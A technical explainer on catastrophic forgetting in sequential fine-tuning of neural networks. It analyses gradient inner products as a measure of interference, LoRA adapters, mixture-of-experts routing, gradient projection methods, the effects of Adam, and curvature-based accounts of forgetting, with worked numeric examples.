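# Gradient interference between tasks in sequential fine-tuning, and whether routing or gating bounds it

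## Sequential fine-tuning, forgetting and routed networks

Training a neural network adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, until the outputs suit some task. Fine-tuning continues this process on a network that has already had long general training, usually with a much smaller dataset and for one particular task. Tasks tend to arrive one after another, and sequential fine-tuning trains one model on each in turn without returning to the earlier tasks' data. Forgetting is the damage that later training does to performance on earlier tasks. *Continual Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models via Program Memory* (Le and Venkatesh, 2026) gives the example of a clinical model that learns diagnosis and is later updated for treatment recommendation, which it gets better at while getting worse at diagnosis. One family of remedies sends different tasks through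 different parts of the network, which is meant to keep training on one task from changing the parameters another task uses.

### How a later task undoes an earlier one

The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones on some set of examples. Its gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. A gradient step moves every parameter a little way against its entry:

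$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for its gradient, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of the step. (Optimisers in common use, such as Adam, rescale the gradient before stepping. That complication can wait.)

Suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, and its first task has loss $(\theta-3)^2$. At $\theta = 1$ the loss is 4 and the gradient, $2(\theta-3)$, is −4. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves $\theta$ to 1.4 and reduces the loss to 2.56. After enough steps, $\theta$ settles at 3, where the loss is zero. Training on a second task with loss $(\theta+1)^2$ then moves $\theta$ to −1. The first task's loss rises from 0 to 16, even though training worked correctly both times, because the second loss has no term for the first task.

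Interference can be severe even in real networks, which have vastly more parameters than this. Researchers seem to have assumed for a while that it would be mild, and French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, recounts how that changed. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on the 17 sums that involve adding one until it got them all right, and then on the sums that involve adding two. Within five trials of the new sums, its score on the old ones had dropped from 100% to 20%, and by fifteen trials it got none of them right. Ratcliff found the same kind of collapse in 1990 in networks of several types and sizes. Both papers attributed the collapse to the single set of shared weights, but that sharing is also what lets a network generalise. Most early remedies tried to reduce the overlap between the internal patterns that different inputs produce. This helped,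 although French notes that networks with very sparse patterns generalised less well to new examples.

### Scoring what survives

The usual scores come from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. After each task in a sequence of $T$ tasks, the experimenter tests the model on all of them and writes the results into a table, where $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ just after training on task $i$. Two summaries matter here:

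$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} R_{T,j} \qquad\qquad \text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1} \left(R_{T,j} - R_{j,j}\right)$$

ACC is the average accuracy after the last task. BWT, backward transfer, is the average change in the earlier tasks' scores between the moment the model had just learned them and the end of the sequence. Negative values mean forgetting. With invented numbers for three tasks:

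| Accuracy (%) | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| after training on A | 90 | 50 | 45 |
| after training on B | 72 | 88 | 48 |
| after training on C | 60 | 80 | 91 |

ACC is the average of the bottom row, (60 + 80 + 91)/3 = 77. Accuracy fell from 90 to 60 on task A and from 88 to 80 on task B, so BWT = (−30 − 8)/2 = −19. BWT excludes task C because no task was trained after it.

Neither number is enough alone. A rather different model, one that lost 19 points on each of two tasks, would also have a BWT of −19. A model that learns little can score zero because it has little to forget. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato saw something similar on 20 tasks made from rotated handwritten digits. One of their baselines gave every task its own small network, with a twentieth of the usual hidden units. It forgot nothing, but its accuracy after one pass through the data was only 56%. Their own method,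 which used a shared network and stored some old examples, reached 86%, with slightly positive backward transfer.

Test accuracy can overstate forgetting. French describes a "savings" measure, which counts how long a network takes to relearn the old material. Networks that failed every test on that material could often relearn it very quickly, so some of the old learning must have survived in the weights (later work found cases where it had not). Accuracy can also understate forgetting, because the loss may rise for some time before any answer changes from right to wrong. This matters here because the theory of gradient interference concerns losses, while most experiments report accuracies.

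### LoRA adapters

Few people fine-tune every parameter of a large language model. The common shortcut is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. Much of a language model consists of weight matrices that multiply a vector $x$. LoRA freezes such a matrix, $W_0$, and adds a trainable product of two thin ones:

$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is small. The adapter has $r(d+k)$ parameters, compared with $dk$ in $W_0$. For a $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix and $r = 16$, the adapter has 131,072 parameters, about 0.8% of the matrix's 16.8 million. $A$ starts with random entries and $B$ with zeros, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. After training, $BA$ can be added to $W_0$ so that the model runs at its original speed.

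Freezing $W_0$ protects the pretrained weights, but the outputs still change because they also depend on the adapter. In sequential LoRA, the standard baseline, each task starts from the $A$ and $B$ trained on the previous task. All the tasks therefore share one small set of trainable parameters, much as the addition problems in the 1989 experiment shared one network's weights.

How much a model forgets seems to depend heavily on the setup. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained adapters for Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, on news classification, then sentiment, then information extraction. Plain fine-tuning ended with an ACC of 77.34 and a BWT of −21.88. The last task's score was 98.44, which implies that the two earlier tasks averaged about 89% just after the model learned them and about 67% at the end. When the training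 mix also included a small share of old examples, ACC was 90.89 and BWT was −1.17. These are averages of only two runs, but the gap is large. It suggests that one adapter had room for all three tasks, and that plain fine-tuning forgot the earlier ones because nothing in the training pushed the model to retain them.

*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026) reports a much better result for LoRA. On a sequence of four language tasks with BERT, an older and far smaller model, full fine-tuning lost 19.9 points on average and LoRA lost 0.6. Pandey attributes this mainly to freezing parameters, since forgetting fell sharply in any setup that froze more than about 95% of them. But final accuracy was 64.5% for full fine-tuning and 59.5% for LoRA. Adding back the forgotten points gives an average accuracy, when each task was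 fresh, of roughly 79% for full fine-tuning and 60% for LoRA. Random guessing would get 50% on these two-answer tasks, so a good part of LoRA's low forgetting here seems to come from its having learned little to begin with.

### Experts and routers

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces one block of a network with several parallel blocks, the experts, and adds a small trainable component, the router, that weights them afresh for every input. The idea goes back to 1991. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, brought it to large language models in roughly its present form. The layer's output is

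$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $G_i(x)$ is its gate, the number by which the layer multiplies that output.

In soft routing, the router gives each expert a score, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 become 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Top-$k$ routing keeps only the $k$ highest scores and applies the softmax to those. With $k = 2$, the same scores give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two experts get exactly zero. Large models use top-$k$ routing because the layer doesn't need to compute the experts with zero weight, so it can have thousands of experts but use only the compute of a few.

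Gates of exactly zero can also reduce forgetting. An expert with a gate of zero contributes nothing to the output, so it receives no gradient from that input and the training step for that input does not change it. Softmax weights can become tiny but never reach zero, so they don't block the gradient completely. The exact zeros of top-$k$ routing hold only for one input, which in the layer of Shazeer and colleagues is a single position in a text. A task contains many positions, so two tasks could each use every expert even if no position uses more than two.

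### Blending outputs and blending weights

The MoE formula runs the experts separately and then mixes their outputs. The alternative is to mix the experts' weights first and run the input once through the merged expert. *Soft Merging of Experts with Adaptive Routing* (Muqeeth, Liu and Raffel, 2023) does this with one routing decision per example, largely to save computation. By the paper's formulas, mixing the weights takes about an eighth of the computation of running every expert when there are eight experts and the text is 128 tokens long.

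If each expert is nothing but a matrix, the two procedures give the same answer, because multiplication distributes over the sum:

$$\sum_i g_i\,(W_i x) = \Big(\sum_i g_i W_i\Big)x$$

*CondConv* (2019) used this identity to reduce the computation in image networks, and *cMoLLM at Scale* (2026) states it as a theorem about MoE layers with linear experts. The identity fails when the experts contain a nonlinear step. Suppose one expert computes $\max(0, x)$ and another computes $\max(0, -x)$. At $x = 1$ their outputs are 1 and 0, which average to 0.5. But averaging their weights, 1 and −1, gives a weight of 0 and therefore an output of 0.

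LoRA adds a wrinkle of its own. Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts*, define routing between adapters as a blend of the $A$ matrices and, separately, a blend of the $B$ matrices. The product of two averages is not the average of the products. In the notation used above, with two adapters at equal weight, the blend is

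$$\tfrac14\left(B_1A_1 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1 + B_2A_2\right)$$

and the two middle terms pair one adapter's $B$ with the other's $A$. Neither adapter saw those combinations in its own training. It still works decently in practice: routing had the lowest loss of the methods that Lotfi and colleagues compared, apart from one with access to the true task labels. But their experts were trained apart and combined later, so that result does not bear on forgetting in a sequence.

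Le and Venkatesh's method, ProCL, also blends weights. It splits a LoRA matrix into blocks of rows, which they call programs, and a router mixes the programs into the adapter the model runs during training.

### The claim and the questions it raises

The argument for all such designs is short. Give the one-parameter model from earlier a second parameter, and let the first task's loss be $(\theta_1-3)^2$ and the second's $(\theta_2+1)^2$. The first task's gradient is then $(2(\theta_1-3),\, 0)$ and the second's is $(0,\, 2(\theta_2+1))$. Multiply them entry by entry, add up, and the result, their inner product, is zero whatever the parameter values. Training on the second task no longer touches the first. If two tasks use different parameters, their gradients cannot collide. Le and Venkatesh make the graded version of this claim for ProCL, that interference "approaches zero as routing specialisation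 sharpens", and they offer a proof. In the toy model the separation came for free, because the example simply assigned each task its own parameter. In a routed network it has to come out of training, which leaves several things to settle:

- Is the inner product of two gradients the right measure of interference? It describes the effect of one very small step, and fine-tuning takes thousands of steps of ordinary size.
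- Do gates shrink that inner product, and by how much, when they are merely small? The answer may differ between a gate on an expert's output and a gate on a block of weights.
- Do trained routers separate tasks at all? The loss rewards correct outputs and has no term for keeping tasks apart. Shazeer and colleagues saw their router drift towards the same few experts, since favoured experts train faster and so attract still more inputs, and they had to add a penalty to stop it. Le and Venkatesh concede that on similar tasks their router may collapse onto a few dominant programs.
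- Does the separation last? The router has parameters too, and later tasks train them. An expert can survive a later task without a scratch and still be of no use to the earlier one, if the router now sends that task's inputs somewhere else.

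## Why the inner product of two tasks' gradients measures interference

For a small enough step on task B, calculus gives the size of the resulting change in task A's loss. Close to the current parameters, any smooth loss is nearly linear, so a small parameter change $d$ changes $L_A$ by about $\langle g_A, d\rangle$. Here $g_A$ is the gradient of task A's loss, and the angle brackets stand for the inner product. A gradient step on task B sets $d = -\eta g_B$, which gives

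$$L_A(\theta - \eta g_B) - L_A(\theta) = -\eta\,\langle g_A, g_B\rangle + \tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_B^{\top} H_A\, g_B + \dots$$

$H_A$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of task A's loss, and the term that contains it is the curvature term. Shrinking the step tenfold shrinks the first term tenfold and the curvature term a hundredfold. For small steps, then, the inner product settles whether task A's loss goes up or down, unless the product is very close to zero. (It is close to zero once task A is fully trained, and the curvature term then takes over, as the exact version of this expansion in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) shows.)

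Because of the minus sign in front, a negative product means that task A's loss rises, which is interference, and a positive product means that it falls, which is transfer. The product is also symmetric, so to first order, a gradient step on B changes A's loss by the same amount as a step on A would change B's loss, given the same starting parameters and learning rate.

Most of a network's parameters sit in matrices, and the gradient for a matrix is a matrix of the same shape. The inner product of two such gradients is the Frobenius product:

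$$\langle G, G'\rangle_F = \sum_{i,j} G_{ij}\,G'_{ij}$$

The Frobenius product of two matrices is the ordinary inner product of their entries. For a whole network, the inner product of two tasks' gradients is the sum of the Frobenius products of the gradients for each weight matrix. Every argument about routing relies on being able to split this sum by layer, block or single parameter.

A two-parameter model is enough to check the formula. The model outputs $w \cdot x$ and has loss $\tfrac12(w\cdot x - y)^2$, so its gradient is the error, $w \cdot x - y$, times the input $x$. Each task has one example, with $x = (1, 0)$ and $y = 1$ for task A, and $x = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $y = -1$ for task B. At $w = (0,0)$ the model outputs 0 for both, and each loss is 0.5. The gradients are $(-1, 0)$ for A and $(0.6, 0.8)$ for B, and their inner product is −0.6.

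A step on B with $\eta = 0.1$ takes $w$ to $(-0.06, -0.08)$ and reduces B's loss to 0.405. The model's output for A becomes −0.06, which raises A's loss to $\tfrac12(1.06)^2 = 0.5618$. The first-order term accounts for 0.06 of that rise, and the curvature term accounts for the remaining 0.0018. With $\eta = 1$, A's loss would rise by 0.78, of which the first-order term accounts for 0.6. The curvature term's share of the rise is therefore 23%, up from 3% with the smaller step.

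### Errors, inputs and shared layers

The example's gradients were errors times inputs, and every linear layer in a network works the same way. Suppose the layer computes $h = Wx$. Backpropagation delivers a vector $\delta$ to it, the gradient of the loss with respect to $h$, which plays the role of the error. The gradient for $W$ is then $\delta x^{\top}$, and for one example from each task

$$\langle \delta_A x_A^{\top},\; \delta_B x_B^{\top}\rangle_F = (\delta_A\cdot\delta_B)\,(x_A\cdot x_B)$$

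In the example, the product of the errors is −1 and the inner product of the inputs is 0.6. Two tasks interfere in a layer when it receives similar inputs from both and their errors push its outputs in opposite directions. If task B's target were +1 instead of −1, the errors would have the same sign, and the same-sized step on B would reduce A's loss to 0.4418. If B's input were $(0, 1)$, the gradients' inner product would be zero for any target.

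In a language model's last layer, $\delta$ is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 at the correct token. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) writes the gradient inner product for that layer in this form. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, the model gives each a probability of 0.25, and two prompts produce the same internal vector, of length 1. The inner product is +0.75 if the prompts have the same correct token and −0.25 if they have different ones. So training on a new task should do more damage when text similar to the old task's has different correct answers than when the answers stay the same.

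There is some evidence that the gradient's error term affects interference. In *A Step Towards Forgetting*, Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026) trained small language models on sentiment classification and then on news topic classification, both with single-token answers. The topic task used the same answer tokens as the sentiment task in one version and different ones in the other. Performance on the sentiment task fell more with different tokens in all nine paired runs. However, the instructions also differed between the versions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the error term.

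In practice, each task's gradient averages over many examples, so the inner product averages over every pair with one example from each task. For text, each pair of examples also requires a sum over every pair of token positions. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) computes these products from the errors and inputs without forming the gradients. This saves memory when twice the squared text length is less than the number of entries in the weight matrix. For a $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix, that means texts of up to about 2,900 tokens.

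The early remedies that French described reduced the second factor, $x_A \cdot x_B$, by making internal patterns overlap less. Routing is meant to keep the two tasks from sharing $W$, and it leaves both factors unchanged.

### How the measure entered practice

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method, Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), uses the sign of the inner product to decide when to change a training step. GEM stores a few examples from each old task. Before each step, it computes the new task's gradient $g$ and, from the stored examples, a gradient $g_k$ for every old task $k$. If $\langle g, g_k\rangle \ge 0$ for every old task, GEM uses $g$ unchanged. Otherwise, it replaces $g$ with the nearest vector that satisfies all these constraints. Rewriting this problem with one unknown per old task, instead of one per parameter, reduces the computation needed to solve it.

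In the two-parameter example, GEM would replace B's gradient $(0.6, 0.8)$ with $(0, 0.8)$. A's loss then stays at exactly 0.5, but B's loss falls only to 0.438 instead of 0.405, because the gradient component that GEM removed would have reduced B's loss further.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato state GEM's two assumptions, that the loss is locally linear and that the stored examples represent the old tasks. Both held fairly well on the rotated digits. With five passes over each task's data instead of one, BWT (as a fraction) fell from −0.08 to −0.40 under plain training, but only from +0.05 to −0.02 under GEM.

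Stricter rules can lose more accuracy on new tasks than they preserve on old ones. Orthogonal Gradient Descent, from 2019, removes every component of the new task's gradient that lies along stored gradients from old tasks, whether that component would harm or help those tasks. Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, tested it on handwritten digits split into five tasks. Final accuracy on the first task was 99.9%, compared with 67.4% for plain training, but on the last task it was 42.7%, compared with 91.0%. Averaged over all five tasks, accuracy was about 68%, compared with 76% for plain training.

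Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, supplied the definitions that this subject now mostly uses. Two examples transfer when the inner product of their gradients is positive and interfere when it is negative. Instead of correcting bad steps, they wanted training to find parameters where gradients agree, so they subtracted a multiple of the product from the loss:

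$$L(x_i) + L(x_j) - \alpha\,\langle g_i, g_j\rangle$$

Minimising this directly requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. Their algorithm approximates it by training on a sequence of old and new examples, then moving the parameters only part of the way from their starting values to their final ones. They also point out that sharing weights raises the potential for both transfer and interference. A routing design that ends the sharing therefore gives up both.

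*Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) applied the idea to language models of up to six billion parameters, trained on several languages in turn, with 100 billion tokens of each. After every 500 batches, the method kept only a tenth of the change those batches had made to the model's weights. This made training more stable, as did replaying old text.

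Gradient surgery applies a similar projection to tasks that train together. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative. When that happens, their method, PCGrad, removes from each gradient its component along the other:

$$g_i \leftarrow g_i - \frac{\langle g_i, g_j\rangle}{\lVert g_j\rVert^2}\, g_j$$

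"Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning" (Yu et al., 2020) reports that its method improved multi-task reinforcement learning by more than 30 percentage points. The paper calls two gradients conflicting when their inner product is negative. Yu et al. expected conflict to do harm only where curvature is also high and one gradient is much larger than the other.

Later results were less favourable to gradient surgery. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that adding up the task losses, with standard regularisation, worked as well as the specialised methods or better. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) cites evidence that PCGrad and related methods can even reduce performance.

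These results are weak evidence against the inner product as a measure of forgetting, because they come from joint training. A joint step subtracts $\eta(g_A + g_B)$ from the parameters, so to first order task A's loss changes by $-\eta(\lVert g_A\rVert^2 + \langle g_A, g_B\rangle)$. The $\lVert g_A\rVert^2$ term can outweigh a negative inner product. In the two-parameter example, one joint step reduces both losses to 0.4608 even though the inner product is −0.6. In sequential fine-tuning, the $\lVert g_A\rVert^2$ term is missing, so a negative inner product increases task A's loss to first order.

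Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Uni-Perceiver-MoE*, made the product into a metric and used it to argue for mixture-of-experts layers. They wanted to know how much a step on task $j$ helps task $i$, compared with a step on task $i$ itself:

$$\mathcal{I}_{i,j} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\Delta_j L_i}{\Delta_i L_i}\right]$$

$\Delta_j L_i$ is the drop in task $i$'s loss after a step of fixed length along task $j$'s gradient, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over batches. A value of 1 means that the step helps as much as a step on the task's own data, and negative values mean harm. They measured it in two blocks of a model that handles both images and text, from 100 batches per task:

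| Step on | Effect on | 4th block | 12th block |
|---|---|---|---|
| captioning | image classification | 1.29 | −2.45 |
| captioning | masked-word prediction | 0.68 | −1.05 |
| masked-word prediction | image classification | −0.57 | −2.91 |
| image classification | masked-word prediction | 0.07 | −1.65 |
| image classification | captioning | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| masked-word prediction | captioning | 0.01 | 0.19 |

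In the early block, captioning steps helped image classification more than classification's own steps did. In the late block, captioning steps hurt classification more than twice as much as its own steps helped. If this pattern is general, tasks would benefit more from separate parameters in late layers than in early ones.

The smaller entries may be unreliable. The inner product is symmetric, so the two entries for each pair of tasks should have the same sign. But in the 4th block, masked-word prediction harms image classification (−0.57) while image classification slightly helps masked-word prediction (0.07), and in the 12th block the two entries for captioning and masked-word prediction also have opposite signs. This is likely because the metric averages ratios. When a task's own step barely helps on a batch, the denominator is near zero, and that batch can shift the average substantially.

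### Does the product track forgetting in language models?

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, tested this on five language models and four question-answering datasets. They trained each model on the questions it got wrong. Among the questions it already answered correctly, they looked at those whose gradients had a negative inner product with the training gradient, and compared the third with the most negative products to the third with products closest to zero.

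In all twenty combinations of model and dataset, the model forgot more questions from the strongly negative third than from the weakly negative group. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, for instance, Qwen2.5-1.5B forgot 137 of the strongly negative questions (48.9%) and 4 of the weakly negative ones (1.4%). The gap nearly vanished in one case, LLaMA3.2-3B on medical questions, where the model forgot 32 strongly negative questions and 28 weakly negative ones.

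This is good evidence that the inner product matters, but it can't show that the gradients' direction alone explains the interference. A question has a large gradient partly because the model is unsure of the answer, even when it answers correctly, and a correct answer with a thin margin is easier to change to a wrong one. Ranking questions by the raw inner product therefore picks out fragile answers as well as opposed gradients.

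Their second experiment partly addresses that worry by splitting the product into one term per parameter. For the same model and dataset, about 48% of the parameters had positive terms, which summed to +692, and 52% had negative terms, which summed to −1,851. The total of −1,159 therefore reflects a good deal of cancellation. They then froze every parameter with a negative term and trained only the others, which amounts to a gate of 0 or 1 on each parameter. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model had learned 168 new questions and forgotten 188 old ones. With the freezing, it again learned 168 but forgot none.

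The result is striking, but it requires access to the old questions throughout training, which sequential fine-tuning rules out. The experiment also used those same questions both to choose which parameters to freeze and to measure forgetting.

### Raw product, cosine and absolute value

Papers report the interaction in at least three forms, which are not interchangeable. The cosine divides the product by the lengths of both gradients, so it runs from −1 to 1. The absolute value drops the sign. Two small changes to the two-parameter example show the difference, again with one step on B at $\eta = 0.1$:

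| Task B | Raw product | Cosine | Absolute value | Change in A's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as before | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 | +0.0618 |
| target +1 instead of −1 | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0.6 | −0.0582 |
| loss multiplied by 10 | −6 | −0.6 | 6 | +0.78 |

The raw inner product, multiplied by the learning rate, predicts a change in loss, which the cosine alone cannot do. But the raw product depends on the gradients' sizes as well as their directions, and size can reflect irrelevant factors. In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used gradient products to choose training examples that would help a target skill. An example's gradient is averaged over its tokens and tends to be smaller for longer answers, so the raw product favoured short examples. Models trained on those examples did markedly worse, so the researchers used the cosine instead.

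That made sense for ranking examples, but forgetting depends partly on the size of the gradient, and the cosine gives the first and third rows of the table the same score. *AutoScale* (2025) compared 19 ways of weighting task losses in joint training and found that the ones that performed well tended to have task gradients of similar size, which a cosine cannot show. The cosine is also unstable when either gradient is small. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) varied a second task from identical to the first to its exact opposite. The gradients went from aligned to opposed and forgetting grew, but the cosine varied more between these extremes, partly because one gradient could be close to zero there.

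Le and Venkatesh state their result for ProCL in terms of $|\langle G^t, G^{t'}\rangle_F|$, where $G^t$ and $G^{t'}$ are two tasks' gradients. The absolute value discards the sign, which indicates whether the interaction helps or harms. An upper bound on this quantity limits first-order interference from a plain gradient step, but it limits transfer by the same amount, so a small value doesn't show which of the two the method has prevented.

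### What changes with Adam

The derivation assumed that the step follows task B's gradient. Language models usually train with Adam, which keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares, and moves the parameters by $-\eta u$, where

$$u = \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

entry by entry, with $\epsilon$ a tiny constant. The first-order change in task A's loss is therefore $-\eta\langle g_A, u\rangle$, and this is the product that matters.

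The inner product of task A's gradient with Adam's update direction $u$ can have the opposite sign from the plain inner product of the two tasks' gradients. On its first step, Adam moves every parameter with a non-zero gradient by almost the same amount, so B's gradient of $(0.6, 0.8)$ becomes a $u$ of $(1, 1)$. Changing task A's input to $(1, -0.9)$ makes its gradient $(-1, 0.9)$. The plain product is then $-0.6 + 0.72 = +0.12$, which predicts transfer, and a plain gradient step on B reduces A's loss from 0.5 to 0.488. The product with $u$ is $-1 + 0.9 = -0.1$, and an Adam step on B raises A's loss from 0.5 to 0.510.

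Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, took single Adam steps on individual training examples and recorded the actual change in a validation loss. The plain inner product of the gradients had a correlation of 0.84 with that change, and the inner product with Adam's own update had a correlation of 0.999. A correlation of 0.84 is decent for ranking tasks roughly, but the plain product may still have the wrong sign when it is small.

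Rescaling can also make the inner product of orthogonal gradients non-zero. The gradients $(-2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$ are orthogonal, but once Adam turns the second into $(1, 1)$, the product is −1. If no entry is non-zero in both gradients, as with $(-2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, rescaling each entry leaves the product at zero. This is an advantage of separate parameters over projection. However, Adam can keep moving a parameter whose current gradient is zero, because $m$ still holds earlier gradients.

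Those earlier gradients matter a lot, though mostly the ones from the new task. Ruscio and colleagues split each Adam update into the part from the current gradient and the part from stored history, and took the product of each with the old task's gradient. They looked in particular at how much probability the model moved away from the old task's answers altogether. In all 13 runs analysed this way, the current gradients, summed over training, lowered the loss on the old answers and the history raised it. In one run the history accounted for a loss increase of 11.2 nats (the unit of log-loss) and the current gradients for a decrease of 2.7, while the actual loss rose by 10.5. A prediction based only on the current gradients, even with Adam's rescaling, would have been transfer rather than interference.

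Most of the harm came from new-task gradients that were at least five updates old. Clearing the gradient history partway through training lowered the final loss on the old task in all six model-and-seed combinations tested with Adam. Part of that benefit may just reflect slower learning of the new task, since it almost disappeared for one of the two models when runs were compared at equal progress on that task.

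Ruscio and colleagues sampled individual updates from runs of two of the models and found 19 that raised the old task's loss by more than 0.05 nats and passed their numerical checks. In 17 of them, the first-order estimate, which is the inner product of the old task's gradient with Adam's actual step, accounted for most of the rise.

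## What the inner product misses

Ruscio and colleagues recomputed the old task's gradient at every update they examined. Computing the inner product only once, at the checkpoint between two tasks, can give exactly zero even if the model later forgets a great deal.

The two-parameter model from the previous section is an example. Task A has input $(1, 0)$ and target 1, so gradient descent from $(0,0)$ ends at $w = (1, 0)$, where A's error, loss and gradient are all zero. The inner product of a zero gradient with any other gradient is zero, whatever task B is. For task B, with input $(0.6, 0.8)$ and target −1, the model now outputs 0.6, which is off by 1.6. The smallest change to $w$ that corrects this is

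$$\Delta = -1.6 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) = (-0.96,\ -1.28)$$

and plain gradient descent on B ends up there too. The output for task A falls from 1 to 0.04, and A's loss rises from 0 to $\tfrac12(0.96)^2 = 0.4608$. A's Hessian has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so the curvature term, $\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}H_A\Delta$, is also 0.4608. It accounts for all of the forgetting.

### Forgetting as a curvature term

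*Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, by Julius Störk, proves a general version of this. Take a network whose layers stay frozen except for a linear output layer with weights $w$, and write $\phi(x)$ for the features that the frozen part computes from an input. Let $\Sigma_A$ be the average of $\phi(x)\phi(x)^{\top}$ over task A's inputs, and let $\Delta$ be the total change in $w$ during training on B. Then

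$$\Delta L_A = \tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}\Sigma_A\,\Delta$$

The theorem assumes that the features are fixed, that some $w$ fits task A perfectly apart from noise in the targets, and that training uses gradient descent on a quadratic loss and converges on A before B begins. Under these assumptions, A's loss exceeds its minimum by $\tfrac12(w - w_A)^{\top}\Sigma_A(w - w_A)$, where $w_A$ is the solution for A. Substituting $w = w_A + \Delta$ gives the result.

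Forgetting therefore grows with the square of the distance moved, but only movement along directions that A's inputs use counts. In the example, the larger part of $\Delta$, the −1.28, did no harm because A's input is zero in that position. Changing $w$ by $(0, -2)$ instead would have fitted B perfectly and left A's loss at zero. Gradient descent took the shorter route because B's loss has no term for A. (A harmless route doesn't always exist, since two tasks may need different outputs from the same features.)

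Without frozen features, the matrix $\Sigma_A$ gives way to an average of Hessians. For any twice-differentiable loss,

$$\Delta L_A = \langle g_A, \Delta\rangle + \tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}\bar H_A\,\Delta$$

Here $g_A$ is A's gradient at $w_A$, which now stands for all the weights at the end of training on A. The matrix $\bar H_A$ is a weighted average of A's Hessians along the straight line from those weights to the weights after B:

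$$\bar H_A = \int_0^1 2(1-s)\,H_A(w_A + s\Delta)\,ds$$

The formula comes from treating A's loss as a function of the position $s$ along this line and applying Taylor's theorem with its exact remainder. The factor $(1-s)$ gives more weight to curvature near the start, because an early bend in the loss affects the slope over the rest of the line. The formula holds even if training did not follow the line, because the change in A's loss depends only on the two endpoints. If A had converged, the gradient term is zero, and the term with the path-averaged Hessian accounts for the whole change.

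Störk checked the frozen-feature formula on 160 pairs of tasks with a linear output layer, and it matched the measured forgetting to machine precision. For networks trained end to end, the correlation between predicted and actual forgetting was about 0.93 to 0.95 in shallow networks, up to moderate learning rates, but only about 0.2 to 0.4 in deeper ones. With the path-averaged Hessian, the correlation was 1.00 at every depth tested. Because the general formula is an identity, this mainly confirms that the numerical estimate of the average was good. The estimate also requires the weights after training on B and some of A's data, so it can explain forgetting afterwards but not forecast it.

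The frozen-feature formula probably applies to fewer models than the paper suggests. The paper counts parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which includes LoRA, among the cases where the formula is exact. That is right for a linear output layer on a frozen network, but a LoRA adapter is a product of two trainable matrices, $A$ and $B$. If $A$ and $B$ are single numbers that both go from 1 to 2, their product goes from 1 to 4, whereas a linear approximation at the starting values gives 3. Adapters in early layers also change the inputs of later layers. Sequential LoRA therefore needs the general formula.

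Forgetting can also be expressed without reference to the parameters. If the loss is squared error and the model fitted A perfectly, forgetting is half the mean squared change in the model's outputs on A's inputs. If the loss is cross-entropy, as is usual for language models, and the model had converged on A, forgetting is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, from the old predictions on A's inputs to the new ones. Large changes to the weights therefore cause no forgetting if they don't change the outputs on A's inputs.

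### The same forgetting, step by step

This result is compatible with the previous section, where a first-order estimate explained most of the rise in loss in 17 of 19 harmful updates, because the two use A's gradient at different points. Störk's formula uses the gradient once, before training on B begins. A step-by-step account recomputes it before every step, and after the first step it is no longer zero. Once the weights have moved by a small amount $d$ from A's solution, A's gradient is about $H_A d$. Curvature therefore creates a gradient for task A, and later steps on B conflict with it.

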